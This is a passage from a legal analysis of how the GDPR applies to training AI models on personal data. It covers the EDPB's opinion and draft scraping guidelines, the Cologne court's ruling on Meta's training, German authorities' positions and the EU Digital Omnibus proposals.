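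The draft guidelines give two examples of what users can reasonably expect. If a freely accessible platform does not prohibit scraping and tells its users that it may happen, they can reasonably expect developers to train AI on what they upload. They cannot reasonably expect this if the platform blocks scrapers and expressly rules out AI training. Both examples concern people who uploaded their own data, so they do not cover the case of Mia Müller, whom somebody else called a liar on a web page.

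Tsakiliotis objects that expectations belong to individuals, but a developer that scrapes millions of pages can only assess them for whole groups. He argues that it would be absurd to conclude that everyone with data online should have expected AI training, regardless of where and why the data appeared. The draft reduces this problem by distinguishing between types of website, but it still assigns the same expectation to everyone on a site.

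### Mitigating measures

If the balance seems to favour the data subjects, the controller can still change the result with additional safeguards that offset the particular burden of the training. Under paragraph 97, measures that the GDPR already requires do not count, because every controller must take them anyway.

The right to object shows the difference. Under Article 21 GDPR, people must give reasons relating to their particular situation, and the controller can refuse if it has compelling grounds. An opt-out that requires no reasons and takes effect before training gives them more than this, so it counts. The Board's other examples include:

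- a delay between collecting the data and training on them, so that people have time to exercise their rights
- erasure on request even where Article 17 does not require it
- replacing names and e-mail addresses in the training data with invented ones
- a procedure for people to report that a model reproduces their data
- for scraping, leaving out particularly intrusive websites, and an opt-out list for people who do not want the developer to collect their data from certain sites
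- after release, filters that stop the model from outputting personal data.

The Board also lists respect for robots.txt, a file in which a website's operator tells automated programs which pages not to access, as a mitigating measure. The 2026 draft moves this to data minimisation, as something a developer "should" do before collecting data. If the final version keeps this change, a developer could hardly present respect for robots.txt as a voluntary additional measure.

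Gibson Dunn calls the distinction between required and additional measures unhelpful and hard to apply. The Board itself accepts in paragraph 98 that the same measure may be compulsory in one case and voluntary in another. Tsakiliotis doubts whether better data security can make up for a loss of control. That doubt is justified for pseudonymisation and output filters, which protect people without giving them a say. An unconditional opt-out does give people a say if they learn of it in time. After training, it is much less useful because, as the EDPB acknowledges in the draft, developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model.

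### What an authority can order

If the developer fails the test and has no other legal basis, the training was unlawful. The supervisory authority can then fine the developer, temporarily restrict the processing or order it to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. Where partial erasure is impossible, the authority can order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both (paragraph 114). It can order erasure without a request from a data subject.

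Any such order must be proportionate. The authority may consider the risks for data subjects, the gravity of the infringement, the volume of personal data, whether the measure is technically and financially feasible, and whether the developer can repair the violation by retraining the model. Erasing a large model would destroy most of what the developer spent on training it, so an authority would need strong reasons to order this if retraining or a narrower measure would be enough. National law can add consequences. The Board mentions Italy, whose data protection code prohibits the use of data processed in breach of the rules.

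### One chatbot in three scenarios

Suppose a furniture retailer in Hamburg adopts a customer service chatbot, and the developer trained the underlying model on forum posts it had scraped without a legal basis.

**In scenario 1, the developer runs the chatbot.** The model still contains personal data, and the developer remains the controller for them. Whether the unlawful training also makes the operation unlawful depends on the case, including whether training and operation serve separate purposes. If the developer relies on legitimate interest for the operation, the earlier violation counts against the developer, for instance because the forum's members did not expect this use. An order to erase the data would also stop the developer from using them in the chatbot, so the retailer could lose its chatbot without having broken any rule.

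In the second scenario, the retailer runs the model on its own server. If the model still contains personal data, the retailer is a controller for that data and must show that its own processing is lawful. Under paragraphs 129 and 130, the authority should consider whether the retailer appropriately checked that the developer had not trained the model unlawfully. The retailer should ask where the data came from, whether they originate from a data breach, and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. If there is such a finding, the retailer cannot plausibly claim that it did not know.

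How thorough the check must be depends partly on the risks for the people in the training data. The retailer would probably ask the developer for a description of its sources, its legitimate interest assessment and information about pending proceedings. Gibson Dunn also advises buyers to consider contractual protection in case an order against the developer affects them. Providers of high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act must declare that they comply with data protection law. An authority may take this declaration into account, but it is not conclusive. A customer-service chatbot will normally not be high-risk, so the retailer would not have such a declaration.

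If the check reveals a violation, the retailer does not automatically have to switch the model off. It must consider the violation, its severity and any built-in filters that prevent access to the personal data when it balances the interests involved. In *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, Jameson, Kowalczuk-Pakula and colleagues, lawyers at Bird & Bird, say such a company can protect itself either by demonstrating that the model is anonymous or by satisfying itself that the developer did not obviously train it unlawfully. They warn that an earlier deletion order could still defeat the second defence.

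**Scenario 3: the developer anonymises the model before delivery.** The GDPR then does not apply to the operation of the model. It does apply to the messages that customers type into the chatbot, but the developer's violation does not make the retailer's processing of these messages unlawful. For this result, somebody must be able to demonstrate that the model is anonymous, and the developer's assurance alone is not enough.

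Under the third thesis of the HmbBfDI, the developer's violation would not affect the lawfulness of using the model in any of the three scenarios. The Board agrees only for scenario 3. In the other two, the violation can make later use unlawful, and in scenario 2 the retailer must also carry out a check that the HmbBfDI did not require. They disagree because the HmbBfDI assumed that no LLM stores personal data, which would put every case in scenario 3. According to the legal scholar Pesch (2025), two independent sources report that the HmbBfDI gave up this premise at a court hearing in Cologne.

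Scenario 3 can be criticised for rewarding unlawful training. A developer could scrape data unlawfully, anonymise the model and keep it, while a competitor that asked for permission or left the data out would have a weaker one. Gibson Dunn observes that the Board has adopted no general doctrine of the "fruit of the poisonous tree", the American rule that excludes evidence obtained through an unlawful search. The objection is partly answered by paragraph 133, under which authorities keep their powers over the training itself and can fine the developer or order it to erase the dataset. The anonymity test is also hard to pass, so few general chatbots are likely to qualify.

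It is less clear whether an authority could order the developer to erase the anonymous model. Paragraph 133 refers to the full list of measures, which includes erasing the model, but paragraph 134 states that the earlier violation should not affect the model's operation. If authorities cannot order erasure, deterrence depends on whether the fine exceeds what the developer gained.

### Sensitive data and other omissions

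In paragraph 17 the Board lists five subjects it does not analyse: sensitive data, automated decisions about individuals, the compatibility of a new purpose with the original one, data protection impact assessments, and data protection by design. The omission of sensitive data matters most for scraping. Article 9 GDPR prohibits processing data on health, political opinions, religion, sexual orientation and some other subjects unless an exception in Article 9(2) applies, and legitimate interest is not one of those exceptions.

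The Board recalls what the CJEU held in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, its 2023 judgment on Facebook's collection of user data. If a controller collects sensitive and other data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, Article 9 prohibits processing the whole set "if it contains at least one sensitive data item", unless an exception applies. A scrape of the web will almost certainly contain such an item. Even on a gardening forum, one member may mention her diabetes and another a neighbour's politics. Read literally, the rule would prohibit training on the entire collection, even if the developer had passed the legitimate interest test.

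An exception covers data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves. It applies only if they intended, by a clear affirmative action, to make the data accessible to the general public. The gardener with diabetes may have done so, but her neighbour has not, because somebody else wrote about him. Tsakiliotis points out that software can hardly check this for each item.

In the 2026 draft, the EDPB looks for a way out in *GC and Others*, a 2019 judgment on search engines. There the CJEU applied the prohibition to a search engine's operator only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", in particular when a person asks it to review a search result. The Board considers that this can help a developer if:

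- its processing has relevant similarities with that of a search engine
- it collects sensitive data only incidentally, despite measures to prevent this
- it is difficult or impossible to determine in advance whether the data include sensitive items
- it takes effective measures against collecting and spreading them.

The measures apply throughout the model's life. The developer must filter before collection, delete sensitive data as soon as it identifies them, and test the model against attacks. Anyone who uses the model in an AI system, such as the Hamburg retailer, must constantly monitor its output.

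The comparison with search engines is the argument's weak point because a search engine operator can remove a link from its results within minutes, but a developer cannot easily remove a fact from a trained model. The Board leaves the comparison to a case-by-case assessment and stresses that the judgment creates no general exemption. Developers can therefore argue against the literal rule from *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, but a court may not accept the argument.

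### Criticism and the draft scraping guidelines

The most common complaint about the opinion is that it leaves too much open. Jameson and colleagues counted "case by case" 16 times and "may" or "might" 161 times, and expect authorities to diverge. In *The EDPB's Rorschach Test* (2025), the digital rights network EDRi compares the opinion to an inkblot in which everyone sees what they want. EDRi fears that companies will use the ambiguities to evade the rules, and that legitimate interest will weaken the requirement of consent. The industry association CCIA Europe, quoted in the IAPP's *EDPB opinion sheds light on lawful AI training, DPA discretion*, welcomed the confirmation of legitimate interest but wanted more legal clarity.

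Part of the reply is procedural. Jambert and De Cicco (2025), of the Board's Secretariat, note in their presentation *The EDPB Consistency Opinion 28/2024 on AI models* that the request determines the scope of such an opinion and that the short deadline makes public consultation difficult. Gibson Dunn largely accepts this defence. Tsakiliotis defends case-by-case balancing itself, because he sees the likely alternative, a blanket permission for AI training, as a way around consent. Neither the procedural defence nor Tsakiliotis's argument gives companies a usable answer in advance.

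The draft scraping guidelines are more concrete. In one example, a developer that collects public voice recordings for a voice generator without any safeguards cannot rely on legitimate interest. In another, the developer of a text generator uses only freely accessible content that people have manifestly made public, excludes copyright-protected content, limits memorisation, helps people exercise their rights and names its sources. The balancing test is then generally met. Few developers of large models could claim to meet all these conditions, so many real cases fall between the two examples.

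The draft also clarifies when developers must inform people individually. A developer that collects social media and forum posts going back up to twenty years, without direct identifiers, may publish a notice on its website instead. A developer that collects recent data from a closed group of 5,000 people, with their names and e-mail addresses, must contact each of them.

Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) says the Board is unusually candid about the limits of the technology but does not always adjust its requirements to match. The consultation on the guidelines ran from 8 July to 30 October 2026, and they were still a draft in early December. The IAPP's *Web scraping for generative AI is subject to the GDPR* (2026) says major changes to their structure are unlikely, but there could be small, important clarifications.

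## German authorities and courts after the opinion, December 2024 to December 2026

Ten days after the Board adopted the opinion, the BfDI's *Berlin Group adopts working papers on LLMs and data sharing* (2024) announced that an international working group she chaired had adopted a paper on the data protection risks of language models. A much harder test of the opinion came in May 2025, when Meta was about to train its model on adult Facebook and Instagram users' public posts.

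### Meta's training plan and the Hamburg authority

Meta had postponed this training in June 2024 and gave the DPC a revised plan after the opinion. The DPC consulted the other European authorities and made recommendations, and Meta added further safeguards, including a right to object and the removal of some identifiers from the data. The DPC did not prohibit the training, but required Meta to report in October 2025 on how well the safeguards worked. On 14 April 2025 Meta announced that it would start the training on 27 May.

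Meta's German office is in Hamburg, but the DPC is the lead authority. To act alone in such a case, a national authority needs the urgency procedure in Article 66 GDPR, which allows provisional measures on its own territory for up to three months. According to press reports cited by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the Hamburg authority opened urgent proceedings shortly before the training was due to start and gave Meta until 26 May to respond. It intended to keep the data of people in Germany out of the training for at least another three months. The proceedings were compatible with its 2024 paper, which required a legal basis for training. Hamburg did not pursue the procedure after a court in Cologne ruled in Meta's favour.

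### The Cologne judgment on legitimate interest

The consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW had applied to the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an injunction on 12 May. The court heard the case on 22 May, when the Hamburg authority also gave its views, and dismissed the application the next day (15 UKl 2/25). The case concerned only what users had posted publicly, not their conversations with Meta's chatbot. Because these were interim proceedings, the court examined the law only summarily and could not refer questions to the CJEU. Meta had to show only that its version of the facts was more likely than not.

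The court relied directly on the opinion for the first step of the legitimate interest test. Meta wanted to offer an assistant, adapted to regional customs, that answers questions in chats, helps plan holidays and drafts texts. The court found this interest lawful, precise and real, and the Hamburg authority agreed that it was legitimate.

The parties disagreed more sharply over necessity. Verbraucherzentrale NRW used the opinion to argue that Meta could train on anonymised or synthetic data. It also suggested using only conversations with the chatbot, and said Meta had to show that it needed each item of data. The court answered that requirements must not be impossible to meet, since legitimate interest could then never justify AI training. Taylor Wessing (2025), a later note on the judgment, reports that Meta credibly showed it had examined synthetic data and found them less suitable. Hamburg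 accepted necessity in principle but had doubts about particularly intrusive data, such as number plates and credit card numbers. The court found that Meta had addressed this concern by removing identifiers.

The court took its criteria for users' reasonable expectations from paragraphs 93 and 94 of the opinion. It held that users had to expect AI training for anything they posted from 26 June 2024, the starting date in Meta's first announcement, even though Meta later withdrew that plan. The Hamburg authority preferred 27 May 2025. The court found no such expectation for older posts. Users might expect a company to improve its existing service with their data, but Meta was developing a stand-alone model open to everyone, a distinction the authority had drawn at the hearing. Web scraping by other AI companies did not change what users could legitimately expect.

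This finding made little difference to the result. Meta's notice to Facebook users covered everything public they had shared since opening their accounts, so a large part of the data must have been older than June 2024. The court allowed Meta to use those posts too, because users had about six weeks to object or make them non-public. A sworn statement from Meta satisfied the court that the objection forms worked. In Meta's favour, the court also gave weight to the EU AI Act's aim that Europe should take a leading role in AI.

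People who appear in other users' posts could not object themselves. If somebody calls Mia Müller a liar in a public Facebook post, only the account holder can object or withdraw the post. Schools, kindergartens and clubs could not object for their accounts, which may include pictures of children. The court acknowledged both gaps but considered the remaining interference fairly slight. It reasoned that the posts were already public and searchable, and that information that occurs only once is likely to be lost in the mass of training data. For the last point it cited the discussion paper of the LfDI in Baden-Württemberg, but under the opinion, documented attacks on the model itself would be better evidence.

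The court also overstated the Board's role. It saw no reason to depart from mitigation measures that, it said, the Board had developed over several months, partly with Meta's project in mind. The Board had only listed examples for authorities to consider and had not assessed Meta's project. By the court's own account, Meta adopted its safeguards after an exchange with the DPC. The fact that the DPC had not intervened was relevant evidence, but it was not a finding by the Board that those safeguards were sufficient.

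### Sensitive data without the Board's help

The opinion had left out Article 9 GDPR, so the court had to decide how to treat sensitive data without its guidance. It accepted that Meta's dataset would contain such data, and that under *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* a single item can bring the whole dataset under the prohibition. The exception for data that users have manifestly made public covers what they publicly post about themselves, but not what they post about others.

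For these third parties, the court relied on *GC and Others*, the CJEU's judgment on search engines. It concluded that where a developer does not deliberately seek sensitive data, the prohibition applies only after "activation", meaning that the person concerned has asked for the data to be removed from the post or from the training set. The court argued that otherwise nobody could train generative AI on large datasets in the EU, and that the legislature cannot have wanted this. The AI Act states that such models need vast amounts of data but contains no special permission to process sensitive data that turn up incidentally, and the court inferred that the legislature saw no need for one.

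That inference is doubtful. The AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected, as the court says earlier in the judgment, so the Act's silence can hardly relax Article 9. The activation requirement also does not help people who do not know about a post. The court conceded that data can be deleted from a model only to a limited extent if the request comes after training. Meta had promised to leave deleted data out of later training runs, so that the information would gradually fade. The court said it would consider a referral to the CJEU in the main proceedings. The Board's 2026 draft on scraping draws on the same CJEU judgment but sets stricter standards for developers.

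The legal scholar Pesch calls the ruling an extreme negative example of a balancing exercise based on unsubstantiated assumptions. She suspects that the judges did not realise that Meta was training Llama, a general-purpose model. This suspicion goes too far, since the court repeated Hamburg's point about a stand-alone model that anyone can use. But the court described Meta's interest almost entirely in terms of a chat assistant, which is only one use of such a model.

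In August 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein rejected a similar application against Meta from the Dutch foundation SOMI for lack of urgency, without settling the data protection issues. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court I held, in a copyright case between the collecting society GEMA and OpenAI, that OpenAI's models contained memorised song lyrics and that this was a reproduction under copyright law. The court did not apply the Board's test, because copyright does not depend on whether anyone can identify a person. But it rejected the technical claim that parameters cannot contain a text because they consist of probabilities.

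### Did Hamburg abandon its thesis?

Pesch reports that the Hamburg authority gave up its 2024 view at the Cologne hearing, but she does not name her two sources. She also refers readers to a notice by the authority on Meta's training. Hamburg's statements on legitimate interest at the hearing neither confirm nor contradict her report, because they all concerned training rather than what the finished model contains.

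The court used language close to Hamburg's when it described AI systems as parameters for calculating probabilities rather than a data archive. In the next sentence, it added that a model may "remember" personal data and output them, citing the opinion and the LfDI. Hamburg had tried to avoid combining these two claims in its 2024 paper.

### The BfDI's consultation

The BfDI wanted practical information on how to apply the opinion. On 10 July 2025, she opened a public consultation and said in a press release that she wanted to avoid "unrealistic and unclear regulations" (BfDI, 2025). The consultation ran until 31 August and asked seven legal and technical questions and one open question. Her staff presented the results in January 2026. *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen* (Bortnikov and Gosten, 2026) uses a broad concept of memorisation that includes reproducing the substance of a text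 in different words.

They analysed 30 responses. Associations sent 36 per cent of them and companies 17 per cent, so more than half came from business. Researchers sent 13 per cent, law firms and public bodies 10 per cent each, and civil society groups and private individuals 7 per cent each.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Can an LLM be anonymous? | Depends on the risk 67%, always 17%, never 17% |
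| How high is the risk that someone extracts personal data? | Real or high 37%, low 27%, reduced by safeguards 16%, varies 11%, extracted data are not personal 9% |
| What do tests of extraction risk show? | Remaining risk extremely low 33%, little about anonymity 28%, no test is exhaustive 28%, respondent not responsible 11% |
| How can people exercise their rights? | Through measures at system level 76%, impossible to tell whose data are affected 16%, machine unlearning 4%, changes to the law 4% |

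The percentages probably rest on few answers. The slides do not give the number for each question, but the last row fits 25 answers, 19 of them in favour of measures at system level. A few more responses from universities could have changed the results. The respondents also chose to take part, and many have a commercial interest in the answer. The survey therefore cannot show how common each view is among German experts or how likely extraction is. Most of the 27 per cent who called the risk low did not deny that extraction happens, but argued that it affects only public figures, who have different expectations of privacy.

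The consultation is more useful as a collection of arguments and practices. One public body told the BfDI that it treats LLMs as not anonymous on principle, while another called them always anonymous because they are abstract mathematical models. The same question had divided the data protection authorities in Hamburg and Stuttgart a year earlier. Bortnikov and Gosten note that "always anonymous" contradicts the EDPB's opinion.

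On data subjects' rights, respondents described output filters and similar measures as treating the symptoms, but also as the only option that currently works. Retraining without a person's data would be more effective but uses too many resources. Machine unlearning, which aims to remove information from a finished model, is still experimental. One respondent compared it to deleting every official picture of Mickey Mouse, since the model would probably still retain information about the character from copies and references. Where a model contains personal data, filters alone therefore do not fulfil the right to erasure.

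The digital association Bitkom (2025) expressly supported the opinion's definition of anonymity, including its focus on the likelihood of re-identification. It emphasised that training encodes statistical relationships in a model's parameters, and that the opinion does not require developers to exclude all personal data. It added that some personal data can help reduce bias. In academia, Pesch agreed that a model may be anonymous even if some extraction is possible, provided that identification is not reasonably likely.

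They differ on what follows for existing models. Pesch considers it highly likely or even certain that at least some people can be identified from publicly available general-purpose LLMs, because researchers keep extracting personal data from them. A user may need only to ask "Who is…". She therefore classifies these models as personal data and wants developers to produce their own studies instead of assurances. This fits the opinion well, which also places the burden of proof on the developer. She is less strict with companies that only use such a model. Using it for a particular task usually does not increase the risk from its original training, so she thinks authorities should concentrate on the company's own data, especially if the company fine-tunes the model. She warns that removing one person's data may make other people's easier to extract, and accepts that filters may sometimes be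 an adequate substitute for erasure.

### The DSK asks for new law

In a resolution of 12 December 2025, *DSGVO-Reform* (2025), the Data Protection Conference (Datenschutzkonferenz, DSK) of the German federal and state authorities asked the EU legislature for specific legal bases for developing and operating AI, with clear conditions and prohibitions. It named three areas: data scraped from the web, including sensitive data; an organisation's reuse of existing data to build internal models; and the operation of models that have memorised personal data.

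The last of these presupposes that a finished model can process personal data, so the common position of the German authorities was now incompatible with Hamburg's first thesis. Because the resolution lists no individual votes, it does not prove that Hamburg had changed its mind.

The DSK also proposed amending Articles 13, 14 and 15 GDPR so that people learn when an AI system processes their data. Where correction, erasure or objection would require retraining an LLM completely, it asked the legislature to consider measures that protect people equally well, but did not specify them. Most respondents to the BfDI's consultation would presumably suggest filters, but the DSK insists that the level of protection must not fall.

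### The Digital Omnibus

The DSK was responding to the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. According to Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus*, the Commission wanted information to count as non-personal for a controller that lacks reasonable means to identify the person concerned. A new Article 88c would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interest to train, test and validate AI. Article 9(2)(k) would permit sensitive data that appear incidentally in AI training.

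In February 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor supported the article on AI on condition that the legislature added safeguards, according to Agence Europe (2026). In April a draft from the Council, where the governments of the member states negotiate, removed the article. In September *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a statement by ETUCE, the European teachers' unions, attacked a leaked text from the Irish presidency in which the article had reappeared as Article 88bis. On 21 October the Council included the article in its negotiating position. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) confirms the date of that position.

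Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against that position, but the privacy organisation noyb writes in *AI* (2026) that the Council acted with Germany's support. Rudl's account is more specific, and the German objections he describes concern cookies and the lack of an impact assessment, not AI training. Germany may therefore have supported the AI article but rejected the package. The BfDI is independent of the federal government, so the vote does not show her view.

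The Omnibus's data protection rules are not yet law. The European Parliament expects to adopt its position in February 2027 and can negotiate with the Council only after that. *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy* (Kitson, 2026) still described the AI rule as a proposal on 26 November and reported that 64 per cent of 114 compliance professionals in Ireland's financial sector opposed it.

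If the Council prevails, the opinion's test for an anonymous model would largely survive. White notes in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council kept the GDPR's definition of personal data. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Daten-Omnibus* that part of the Commission's idea returns in a new Article 25a. Pseudonymised data would not be personal for a recipient who cannot identify anyone, but would be personal again if the recipient passes them to someone who can. This could help a company that buys pseudonymised training data, but it would help less if the company then published a model from which others could extract those data and identify people.

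The Council also wants the EDPB to explain how pseudonymisation and anonymisation should work in practice. The Commission's proposed Article 41a would have given part of this task to another body. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) argues that the member states should have kept that article because the EDPB is part of an enforcement culture that resists limits on the concept of personal data.

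The critics disagree about how much would change on legitimate interest. According to noyb, companies would automatically have an overriding interest whenever they use personal data for AI. Cornelißen argues that the balancing test still applies because the text refers to Article 6(1)(f). Cornelißen's reading is more convincing, but noyb has a point about the safeguards. The right to object and the duty to take appropriate measures already exist, so neither would count as an additional safeguard under the opinion. ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* had said that the earlier Article 88c "clarifies, but it does not transform".

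The largest change would allow developers to keep incidental remnants of sensitive data in a training set if they had not collected them deliberately. They would have to delete any they found or, where deletion is technically impossible, keep them out of the model's output and away from third parties. This duty would arise without a request from the person concerned, so the Cologne court's activation requirement would lose most of its purpose.

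The Council's position meets only some of the DSK's demands. Its reference to legitimate interest is much less specific than the separate legal bases and prohibitions the DSK had asked for. It also does not help public authorities, which cannot rely on legitimate interest when performing their tasks. The DSK had wanted rules for them too. A federal ministry that wants to train a model on its own files would still need another legal basis.
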